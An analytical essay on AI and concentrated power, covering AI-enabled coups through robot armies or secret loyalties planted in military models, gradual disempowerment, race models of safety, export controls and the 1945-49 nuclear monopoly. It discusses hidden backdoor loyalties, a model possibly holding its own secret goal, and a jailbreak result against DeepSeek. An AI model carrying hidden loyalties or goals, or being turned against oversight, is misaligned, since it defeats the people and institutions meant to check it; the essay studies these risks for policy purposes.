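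A race makes the chance harder to take. Forethought lists military competition as one of the main reasons to expect armies to deploy robots before anyone has settled who controls them. A large lead also makes failure more dangerous. Davidson thinks a democratic United States with a big lead would probably not dominate everyone else, since its companies would compete to sell AI abroad and many influential Americans value allies and trade. A dictator who took over the same country would not be restrained in these ways and might have no equal rival. The entente strategy's success would therefore make the rest of the world more dependent on America's internal checks.

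### Losing control without a coup

Hadshar has since argued that power could become just as concentrated without anyone seizing it. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she described a hypothetical United States in which nobody has lost the vote, but a few companies and government bodies have become far more capable than everyone else, as if each had hired tens of millions of tireless workers. Party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI from large technology companies, and the AI favors people who approve of those companies. Almost nobody has a job, so voters back whoever offers the best handouts, and are fairly content because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment, and shapes what the public believes.

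Ordinary people lose their influence in this scenario because their labor is no longer needed. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on their taxes has to care whether they prosper. If AI does all the valuable work, most people can't exert pressure by striking, and the government no longer depends on their taxes.

Qureshi objected in several ways that nearly everyone would lose power in an AI-enabled coup, including many who are powerful now, so they ought to stop it. Hadshar replied that AI may damage people's ability to understand what is happening, and that journalists and judges will probably need AI to keep up with the flow of information. She added that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union fell partly because they had rivals, which a single dominant power would not have.

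Her scenario assumes more than the robot army scenario does, since AI has to replace most workers, not just soldiers. It is also harder to guard against, because it could happen without anyone breaking the law. A country could have regular elections, working courts and a legal opposition press, and still have lost control of the decisions that matter. A defender of the entente strategy would need to show that these institutions still influence what the government does with AI, not just that they exist.

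### How likely a coup is

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a figure he calls "very made up". He told AXRP that some of the conditions are fairly likely, such as a handful of companies controlling the strongest AI and their leaders using it to gain a little more influence. It seemed less likely than not that an executive would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty, and also less likely than not that it would work. If each of those steps has a 40 percent chance, the chance of both is 16 percent, which is roughly in line with his estimate. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a president could stage a coup by a separate route.

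Some of the best objections come from the same conversation. Davidson does not expect one company's general model to control every drone directly. Armies use many specialized systems that interact in complicated ways, and a hidden loyalty would have to survive in all of them without being caught by security staff who already worry about Chinese spies. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that an executive who can plant a secret goal in a model should fear that the model already has one of its own. Davidson thought companies might trust their own tests too much to be deterred, but he agreed that this fear could deter some of them. These are good reasons to doubt that a company could stage a coup, but they hardly affect the robot-army scenario, because the president in that scenario acts openly.

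An open attempt has a different weakness, because everyone can see it coming and the president's opponents have AI too. Davidson answers that good advice from AI would not let the opponents install their own software in the robots or give them legal authority over the government. That is right once the robots are in place, but he assumes the president is strong enough to win before then and does not explain why the opponents would lose.

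The historical record partly supports him. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but military coups are very rare in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be. That record is weak evidence about an army without soldiers. Elected leaders who weaken the checks on their own power have had more success, as Davidson notes of Venezuela and Hungary, and the robot-army scenario starts with such a leader.

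### How strong the checks are now

The best-known measurements of these checks became much worse for the United States in 2025. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores 179 countries from 0 to 1 on its Liberal Democracy Index, which combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and limits on the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Marina Nord, David Altman and colleagues, 2026) put the United States at 0.79 in 2023 and 0.57 in 2025. In 2025 alone, the country dropped from 20th place to 51st. Congress has to act first in the scenario, and the score for legislative limits on the president fell furthest, losing a third of its value and reaching its lowest point in over a century.

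The election scores held steady in 2025 only because V-Dem updates them in election years, and they still describe the 2024 vote. Staffan Lindberg, the report's editor, told V-Dem that the 2026 midterms would be a critical test.

The numbers come mostly from expert judgment. According to V-Dem, five or more specialists typically rate each feature of a country's political system, and the American score for 2025 probably lies between 0.51 and 0.62. Even so, only 36 of 25,464 yearly observations since 1789 show a larger one-year fall.

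Some political scientists distrust such ratings. They argue that experts have become gloomy about democracy in general and mark down the countries they know, while more objective measures show little recent decline worldwide. General gloom could explain a slow global slide better than the American result, because it should lower many countries' scores together. Most scores barely moved in 2025, and the American fall was about three times the next largest. A bias specific to the United States is still possible, since many of the experts are academics and the administration has put pressure on universities. The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score* reports that Freedom House and Bright Line Watch also found a decline, but both rely heavily on expert judgment too, so they only partly confirm the result.

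Other likely members of a democratic coalition have problems too. Nord and colleagues newly list Britain and Italy among the countries that are becoming less democratic, although both remain democracies. They also find that Brazil, Poland, Botswana, Guatemala and Lesotho reversed their decline before their democracies broke down, in most cases after voters removed the government, though Poland has not yet returned to its 2015 level of democracy. The list leaves out countries that never recovered, so it can't be used to estimate how often countries reverse a decline.

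Brazil is the most relevant case. A court convicted its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, of attempting a coup after he lost the 2022 election, and the commanders of the army and the air force testified that they had refused to take part. A robot army that took its orders directly from the president would have had no commanders who could refuse.

### Repairs, tested on the robot army

Two of Forethought's main proposals would do little in this scenario. One is for the military to buy AI from several independent developers, so that no single company could subvert the whole army. Davidson suggests that one developer's AI might control a robot while another's could shut it down. The other is to audit models for hidden loyalties, with full access to their training data and code. Both are sensible precautions against a treacherous supplier, but here every supplier builds what the government ordered,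 so an auditor would find nothing hidden. Testers could still discover that the robots have no rule for conflicting orders, but that would help only if they found it before deployment and someone with power listened.

Training the robots to put the law first would fix the flaw directly if the law forbids what the president wants. If Davidson's doubts about the Constitution are justified, Congress would have to change the law as well. Somebody must also decide what the law means when the president and his opponents disagree, and a president with excellent AI could make a persuasive legal case for almost anything.

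Forethought considers three ways to settle such disputes and finds a danger in each. Robots that followed the intentions of whoever wrote their rules would give the writers too much power. If they deferred to a court, the judges could stage a coup, and if they relied on their own reading, they might act on an unforeseen loophole. Davidson suggested on AXRP that AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its members were acting in good faith. Filan worried instead that perfectly law-abiding AI could make a country too rigid, since even American independence was illegal.

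Dividing command looks more promising. In one version, junior officers each control a small group of robots, so a president can move a large force only by going through many people. In another, several officials must approve any large operation. Either would restore the ability to refuse orders, which disappeared in step three. Both would also slow the army down, which it will be reluctant to accept when facing a fast enemy. A president could also replace the officers with loyalists, though that would take time and warn Congress and the press.

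Amodei proposes that a court or legal review panel have an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, that designers train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight, or both. A switch would help at step four, where the court has ruled but cannot enforce its ruling. It would have to be hard-wired, so that it worked whatever the AI had learned, and the president's staff, who would presumably maintain the robots, would have to be unable to disconnect it. The court would also have to act quickly, because a coup could be over in a day, and Anthropic waited 27 days for its first court order against the Pentagon. Judges on permanent call could act faster, but that would give a president a strong reason to choose those judges and a foreign enemy a strong reason to steal the switch.

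His proposed ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including by the police, is simple to apply, because people only have to work out where the robots would carry out an order, not whether the order is lawful. Forethought more tentatively suggests a similar rule, under which human soldiers would deal with any uprising by citizens. At step five the president would then have to ask people to clear the streets, and they might refuse. The ban works only if the country still has enough human soldiers to matter and the robots are built to obey it. A president might also get around Forethought's version, which allows the weapons to be used against foreign invaders, by claiming that the protesters were working for one. Or he might put a single loyal operator in charge of a thousand drones and say that they were no longer fully autonomous.

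Wider access to AI would help earlier. Forethought wants legislators from all parties, auditors and many company employees to have strategic AI as good as the president's, which could help them spot the danger in steps one and two. Amodei would give anyone facing regulatory or legal action a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. That would help critics if a government used cheap AI lawyers to pursue them, and it might slow the gradual loss of control that Hadshar describes, but it would not help a protester facing a drone.

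Some safeguards reduce one danger but increase another. Hadshar told Qureshi that audits for secret loyalties could stop a company from staging a coup, but could also stop a well-meaning company from secretly building in a way to disable its models if a government misused them. The Pentagon said it feared Anthropic might do something like this. Government oversight likewise restrains AI companies but gives officials more power that they could abuse.

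Divided command and the domestic ban address this scenario best, because they bring back people who can refuse orders. Both need rules in place before the robots arrive, and Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act. Forethought hopes politicians will agree on such rules while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, since each party has reason to fear a robot army under the other's president.

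## Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028: a long lead or a close race

Even if American checks and balances are weak, an American lead might be better than a close race with China. Anthropic made this argument in its May 2026 paper by describing two versions of 2028, the year by which it expects something like Amodei's "country of geniuses" to exist.

In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the gap is growing. American officials have clamped down on chip smuggling, foreign data centers and distillation. When an American company makes a big advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set the rules for AI. Most of the world runs on American AI, which attracts more allies and more of the best scientists, both of which strengthen the lead. Beijing has reason to cooperate on safety because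 Washington has a lot to offer or withhold.

In the other scenario, American officials do little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's companies and ministries adopt AI so quickly that the small difference in quality hardly matters. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap Chinese AI through their data centers across much of the developing world. Chinese hackers have broken into critical infrastructure in most countries, and democracies are no safer for having invented AI.

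Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the two scenarios present a false choice between extremes. They do leave out some important possibilities. An American president could abuse a long lead, as in the robot-army scenario, or the United States and China could be close but agree on limits.

Anthropic and Amodei fear a multipolar world for three separate reasons. A close race may erode safety, a small lead may keep growing, and a lasting balance may leave several AI-run dictatorships. The third fear is about repression within countries rather than instability between them. A world of permanent police states could be very stable, and that stability is much of the reason to fear it.

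### Whether a close race makes AI less safe

Anthropic expects that if Chinese rivals are just behind, American companies will release models before testing them properly, and governments will put off regulating for fear of falling behind. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei had already said that opponents of American AI laws were arguing that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and that they were right. He saw export controls as a partial way out of this problem. By holding a rival back, they can help a country stay ahead without speeding up and losing time it needs for safety.

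Anthropic adds that Chinese companies are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about China winning, but they do not show that a close race makes American companies careless.

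Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model that tests it. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the model describes each team with three quantities:

- **Capability** is how good the team is at building AI. The capability lead is the difference between the best team and the runner-up.
- **Safety level** runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.
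- **Enmity**, or *e*, is how much the team minds another team winning. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the lead *d*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it takes too many precautions, the laggard can overtake it by taking fewer. The laggard therefore compares two options:

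1. It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the laggard values that success at 1 − *e*, so conceding is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
2. It can overtake. To make up the whole lead, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It values its own success at 1, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *d*.

The laggard concedes as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of about *d*/*e*, the lead divided by enmity, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

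With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. The laggard gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from conceding and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from overtaking, so it gains nothing by cutting safety to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would overtake. The table shows what happens when the lead or the enmity changes.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
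|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

So Anthropic is right that a longer lead makes AI safer if nothing else changes. Doubling the lead cuts the risk from 60 percent to 20 percent, and halving China's enmity would cut it by as much. But if America doubles its lead in a way that also doubles that enmity, it gains nothing.

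Only the laggard's enmity matters in the model, which here means how much China would mind an American victory. Amodei's entente strategy could raise or lower it. Isolating China and building military superiority over it would presumably raise its enmity, while offering it a share in AI's benefits would lower it if Beijing believed the offer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects. Ding thinks tighter chip controls will make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, but that they might still be worth it. Nobody has measured enmity on the model's scale, so the model cannot settle the matter. But a defender of export controls has to argue that they lengthen the lead by a larger proportion than they raise China's enmity.

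### Rivals at home and desperate laggards

In a race with more than two teams, the leader's safety depends on its lead over whoever is second. In late 2026, the runner-up to the best American company is another American company. A two-year lead over China would not let Anthropic slow down if OpenAI were two months behind.

More teams also tend to make the race closer. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every team has an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. The chance rises because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams alone.

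Amodei told ChinaTalk that one law can bind all the American companies, while nobody can impose a law on both the United States and China. This is a good answer, but it means that a lead over China makes AI safer only if Congress passes such a law or the companies find another way to restrain themselves.

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues assumes that the slightest edge guarantees victory and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery, Park and Trager relaxed both assumptions in a preliminary 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They found that races are generally safer when a small edge only improves a team's odds, because the team gains less by cutting corners. But races are more dangerous when the losers' AI can also do harm, because losers tend to be less careful and each team relies on the others to take precautions. Both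 changes seem realistic for the United States and China. Anthropic says that the competition between them has no finish line, which suggests that a close race is less dangerous than the 2013 model implies.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), another preliminary draft, models two countries that learn over time and choose when to use a risky technology. If the laggard is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have much chance, the risk is lower than in a close race, as Anthropic would expect. But a laggard that is both hostile and capable will gamble, and the risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who is some way behind near the end of a race and can win only by cutting a corner. A runner level with the leader has less reason to cheat, and one far behind gives up.

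This is a serious problem for the plan to keep China 12 to 24 months behind. Anthropic describes Chinese AI researchers as world-class and Beijing as highly motivated to lead, which sounds a lot like a hostile and capable laggard. A two-year lead might make China give up, but it might also make it desperate.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead would be safer, but he cites a passage from Armstrong and colleagues about the number of teams when each knows only its own capability, which is irrelevant to the size of a lead. Stafford and colleagues make a much better argument for his view.

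### Tegmark's suicide race

In all these models, a team can make its AI safe if it gives up enough speed. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark objects that nobody yet knows how to make AI safe, so this is a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either finishes the race.

His objection amounts to capping the safety level. Suppose no one can get above 0.1, however slowly they go. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.05 reaches the cap, and a lead ten times as long still leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster.

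Defenders of the entente strategy can reply that the ceiling is not fixed, and that a lead gives researchers time to raise it. Amodei imagined spending six months of a two-year lead on safety, while Tegmark writes that it would be worth waiting another couple of decades. Export controls might provide a long enough lead if solving the problem takes months, but they can't if it takes decades. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard it is to control very capable AI, which a lead over China doesn't change.

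One commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that Amodei thinks permanent dictatorship is much more likely than losing control of AI. Another pointed out that human dictators can rule through AI only if humans keep control of it. If humanity has a 20 percent chance of keeping control, and dictatorship would follow in three-quarters of those cases, then the chance of such a dictatorship is 15 percent and the chance of losing control is 80 percent. Tegmark added that even someone who fears dictatorship much more than losing control would be crazy to build something that nobody can control.

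Another commenter asked what Tegmark would do if China clearly refused to cooperate. Tegmark expects countries to adopt his proposed safety standards out of self-interest, as they have for drugs and aircraft, and he thinks Chinese leaders seem more worried about AI than Western ones. Amodei expects much less cooperation. He told ChinaTalk that the evidence of danger was nowhere near strong enough to make two superpowers give up the technology, and that people who want a pause should make finding such evidence their main task. He guessed that treaties might make things 10 percent safer.

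If China did press on alone, Tegmark's premise would be a reason to keep chips away from it, because an uncontrollable Chinese AI would be a disaster for everyone. His objection is strongest against the entente strategy's call for democracies to build bigger systems quickly. A country could adopt the export controls without rushing to build such systems, though the controls might still make China race harder.

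### Whether a small lead could run away

Anthropic expects compute, as well as AI's help in building its successors, to make a lead grow. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms for training and running its models. By November 2026, AI that speeds up AI research was no longer distant. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

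Tom Davidson examined an economic version of the idea in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Ordinary economic growth is roughly exponential, so if two countries grow at the same rate, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which increases output further. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger, and the larger country pulls away.

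Davidson illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. If two countries start at 2 and 1, and *k* is 0.01 a year, their outputs after 25 years are 4 and 1.33, a ratio of three to one. The ratio is six to one after 40 years and eleven to one after 45. The equation shows how a country could come to dominate the world without invading anyone, though it can describe only a limited period because it gives the larger country infinite output after 50 years.

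Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the other countries could outgrow it if they traded freely among themselves. A country or trading bloc would need more than half of the world's output. Davidson thinks a boost like the one Britain got from the Industrial Revolution could raise the American share to about 70 percent. America and its allies together already have more than half.

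The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. Imitating a technology is much easier than discovering it, which helped Japan and China catch up in the last century. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad. If an American system taught German workers to build better robots in German factories, many of the robots and the knowledge of how to make them would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely route is for America and its allies to extend their chip controls against authoritarian countries, though a small group that had seized power in Washington might also try to stop the spread.

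A commenter on the LessWrong version, *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks copying would get much harder once AI did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and a spy could not get a job in a company staffed by AI. The commenter thinks a head start of years would be enough, and perhaps one of months, unless other countries attacked or imposed a very strict embargo. It is plausible that research methods would be harder to copy, but a foreign company can still take apart a robot or train its own model on an American model's answers.

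The possibility of a runaway lead also strengthens the charge that Amodei is inconsistent. If a lead of a few months can grow into control of most of the world's economy, then the lead he wants for democracies is the concentrated power he warns about. A defender who uses the runaway argument to show that democracies need a lead cannot also describe that lead as modest.

Davidson also sees a danger for the allies. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 might later leave the other 25 behind. He thinks a shared belief in democracy could prevent this, but a small ally with little bargaining power would depend heavily on that belief.

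### A stable world of AI dictatorships

Anthropic gives Xinjiang as an example of how lasting AI-run repression might begin. Security agencies there already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitored communications, and better AI would make this kind of surveillance cheaper and easier to extend.

A lead of one or two years does little on its own to prevent AI surveillance in China. If China gets each new ability two years late, so do its police, but they can do a great deal of spying without the world's best model. Chip controls might help more directly, because watching a billion people takes a lot of computing, however good the software is. But AI keeps getting cheaper, so the controls would mostly delay the surveillance.

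To prevent lasting dictatorship altogether, democracies would have to use their lead to change how China treats its own people. That was part of Amodei's plan in 2024, when he hoped to isolate adversaries until they accepted the coalition's terms. So the fear of lasting dictatorships supports the most ambitious version of the entente strategy, which is also the version that looks most like domination and is most likely to raise China's enmity in the race model. A Chinese leader who expects an American victory to end Communist Party rule has a strong reason to take risks with safety.

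Ding doubts that Chinese AI would spread repression to other countries. He compares the idea to the old American hope that the internet would bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran. The internet didn't do that, and he sees little reason to expect Chinese AI to bring repression to countries whose governments don't already want it. His argument is reassuring about much of the world, but it doesn't help people whose governments already want to repress them.

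### What the lead would be a lead in

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he complains that Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI working in more factories, cars and hospitals. Even a clear lead on general tests might have little military value. He wants to know whether an advantage works reliably outside a test, whether the other side can counter it, whether the leader can use it widely, and how long it will last.

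Anthropic's paper has a partial answer. It describes countries competing on model quality, domestic use, sales abroad and political stability, and Anthropic concedes that China could trail on quality and still come out ahead overall. The paper's best example of a useful lead is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws by itself and combine them into an attack. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and that month Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. A country that gets such a model a few months early can repair its own systems before its rivals can attack them, or break into its rivals' systems first. That lead passes most of Bauschard's tests, except that it may not last long.

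Drones are different because somebody has to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers, and a better model does only some of that. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy new AI abilities in weeks. Ding replies that electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly by improving communications, transport and logistics. One of his readers objected that he hardly considers AI that improves itself quickly, and such AI might well shorten the delay. Still, a lead of a year or two would probably matter first in hacking, and only later in fields where China's factories are an advantage.

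Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. China might attack Taiwan or American AI projects if it thought it would soon lose the chance. Proposals for deterrence between AI powers are meant to address this danger.

### Whether democracies can get that far ahead

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the United States led China in model quality by "at least several months". It hoped to extend this lead to 12 to 24 months, mainly by limiting China's compute. Anthropic cites a projection, based on the companies' product plans, that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Nvidia is the leading American maker of AI chips, and Huawei is its main Chinese rival. Anthropic also cites a study's estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

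A rough calculation suggests that an elevenfold advantage in compute could produce the lead Anthropic wants. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a country with an eleventh of the compute could match today's best model in about 21 months. If both countries also doubled their compute every year, it would take about 14 months. But the calculation assumes that the controls work, that China finds better methods as quickly as America does, and that nothing else affects the lead.

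The controls certainly have gaps. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Amodei had said a million chips would cost close to $100 billion, so this case may have involved 25,000 or more. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Existing controls do not prevent this because they cover chip sales but not renting time on chips abroad.

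Amodei used to worry less about foreign data centers because the owner can cut off a customer at any time, though he noted that the customer keeps any model it has already trained. By May 2026, Anthropic wanted the government to close this route too.

Distillation is another way around the controls. Anthropic says Chinese companies use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers they need from American models. Ding is unimpressed by the complaint because Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's moral authority, but it is irrelevant to how much distillation helps China.

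### Compute and algorithms

Some evidence from within Anthropic suggests that compute matters less than its policy paper implies. The paper claims that most improvements in AI have historically come from using more compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the progress in recent years. Both statements can be true if the balance has shifted, but export controls on chips don't restrict the spread of algorithmic ideas.

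Kaplan also revealed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. About 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in two months. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips in early 2025, though only about 10,000 of them were H100s. He added that export controls were meant to stop a company from getting something like a million chips, not tens of thousands. So a leading Chinese company that knows how to train a frontier model may already have enough chips to do it.

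Working out the method is the expensive part. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to try out new ideas. Some ideas also work only on a large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A company with few chips would gain little from copying such a method, and might never discover it.

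Export controls therefore probably do more to slow China's research and limit how many people and agencies its companies can serve than to prevent any single training run. That could still produce a lead, but good ideas can spread despite the controls. Forethought notes that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to imitate just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing time to answer.

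### The gap in late 2026

Recent estimates of the gap seem to disagree. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 10 to 15 percent over the year before mid-2026, then by 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, though the Chinese state owns the newspaper. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

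A 3 percent gap between models can also be a nine-month gap. If the best American model scores 90 on a test today and the best one scored 87 nine months ago, a Chinese model that scores 87 today is about 3 percent and nine months behind. The percentage gap shrinks as models approach a perfect score, even if the follower stays just as many months behind. Comparisons of public models can also miss systems like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to everyone. The estimate in months is therefore more useful for judging a buffer, and even the upper end of Ahmed's range falls short of the 12 months that Anthropic considers the minimum.

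It still doesn't show how long America could safely slow down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's abilities into those it develops with its own chips, researchers and data and those it gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation, spying and the use of American models. If most of China's progress comes from America, it would slow down when America did, and a nine-month lead could last much longer. If most of it is homegrown, China would continue at nearly its present speed and use up the lead in about nine months.

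They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is easier to stop than most other channels. Stopping it would help even if America's own pace did not change and, unlike building bigger models faster, would not use up any of the time a lead is supposed to provide.

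## Deterrence between AI powers: the nuclear precedent and the mutual sabotage proposal

In the race models, a country that falls behind either takes more risks or gives up, but in reality it could also attack the leader's data centers. If a serious attempt to get far ahead in AI would provoke such an attack, defenders of the entente strategy can't simply say that a balance of power is unstable and a lead is safer.

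The nearest precedent for a decisive democratic lead is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

### The American offer and the Soviet refusal

American officials seriously considered giving up their nuclear monopoly, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which draws mainly on the work of historians. In March 1946 a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in stages.

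President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch made it much tougher. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied a few days later with a plan of his own.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet atomic resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up only after the control system is in place | The United States destroys them within three months |
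| Control | An international authority runs the dangerous plants and inspects or licenses the rest | Two UN committees report to the Security Council |
| Violations | Swift punishment, which no country can veto | Each country sets penalties in its own law, and the veto remains |

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal its only two bargaining chips, the state of its research and the size of its uranium supply, before the United States decided whether to go ahead. Gromyko's plan was just as lopsided, because the United States would have disarmed with no good way of checking whether anyone else was building a bomb. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it.

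Better diplomacy probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, did not seem to fear an arms race, and refused to let foreign inspectors roam his country. Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed so much about Soviet defenses that even a friendlier Soviet government would have felt unsafe. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory.

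The nuclear monopoly made Washington less willing to compromise. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the uranium. A popular joke in Washington was that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Neither country had much reason to accept a bad deal, because the United States thought it had time to wait and the Soviet Union thought it could catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

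### Why the monopoly did not lead to conquest

Some people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. He expected Stalin to back down, but he admitted to the BBC in 1959 that you can't make a threat like that unless you are prepared to have your bluff called.

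Truman never issued such an ultimatum. He seems to have had moral objections to using the bomb again, and told officials in 1948 that it was a weapon for wiping out women and children, not an ordinary military one. He also faced practical obstacles. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet army was still large enough to overrun Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. A 1950 policy paper for Truman, NSC-68, rejected preventive war for much the same reason, and added that many Americans would find it repugnant.

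A defender of the entente strategy can fairly point out that the United States, a democracy, was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not try to conquer anyone. I think this is real evidence, but only about a monopoly that was too weak for conquest. If powerful AI made a war as one-sided as Amodei imagines, only the moral and political obstacles to conquest would remain.

The monopoly also did surprisingly little to make the Soviet Union more willing to reach agreements. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, first took a hard line, then turned to cooperation in late 1945 after he realized that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when he still had no bomb. This history is evidence against a plan that relies on rivals accepting the coalition's terms because of its large lead.

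Atoms for Peace, Amodei's model for sharing AI's benefits, also had mixed results. Countries received help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for promising not to build weapons, and the program led to the international inspection agency that still operates. But Summerscales writes that France, India and Pakistan received this help and later built weapons. The Soviet Union rejected the program as a propaganda tool for keeping the West dominant.

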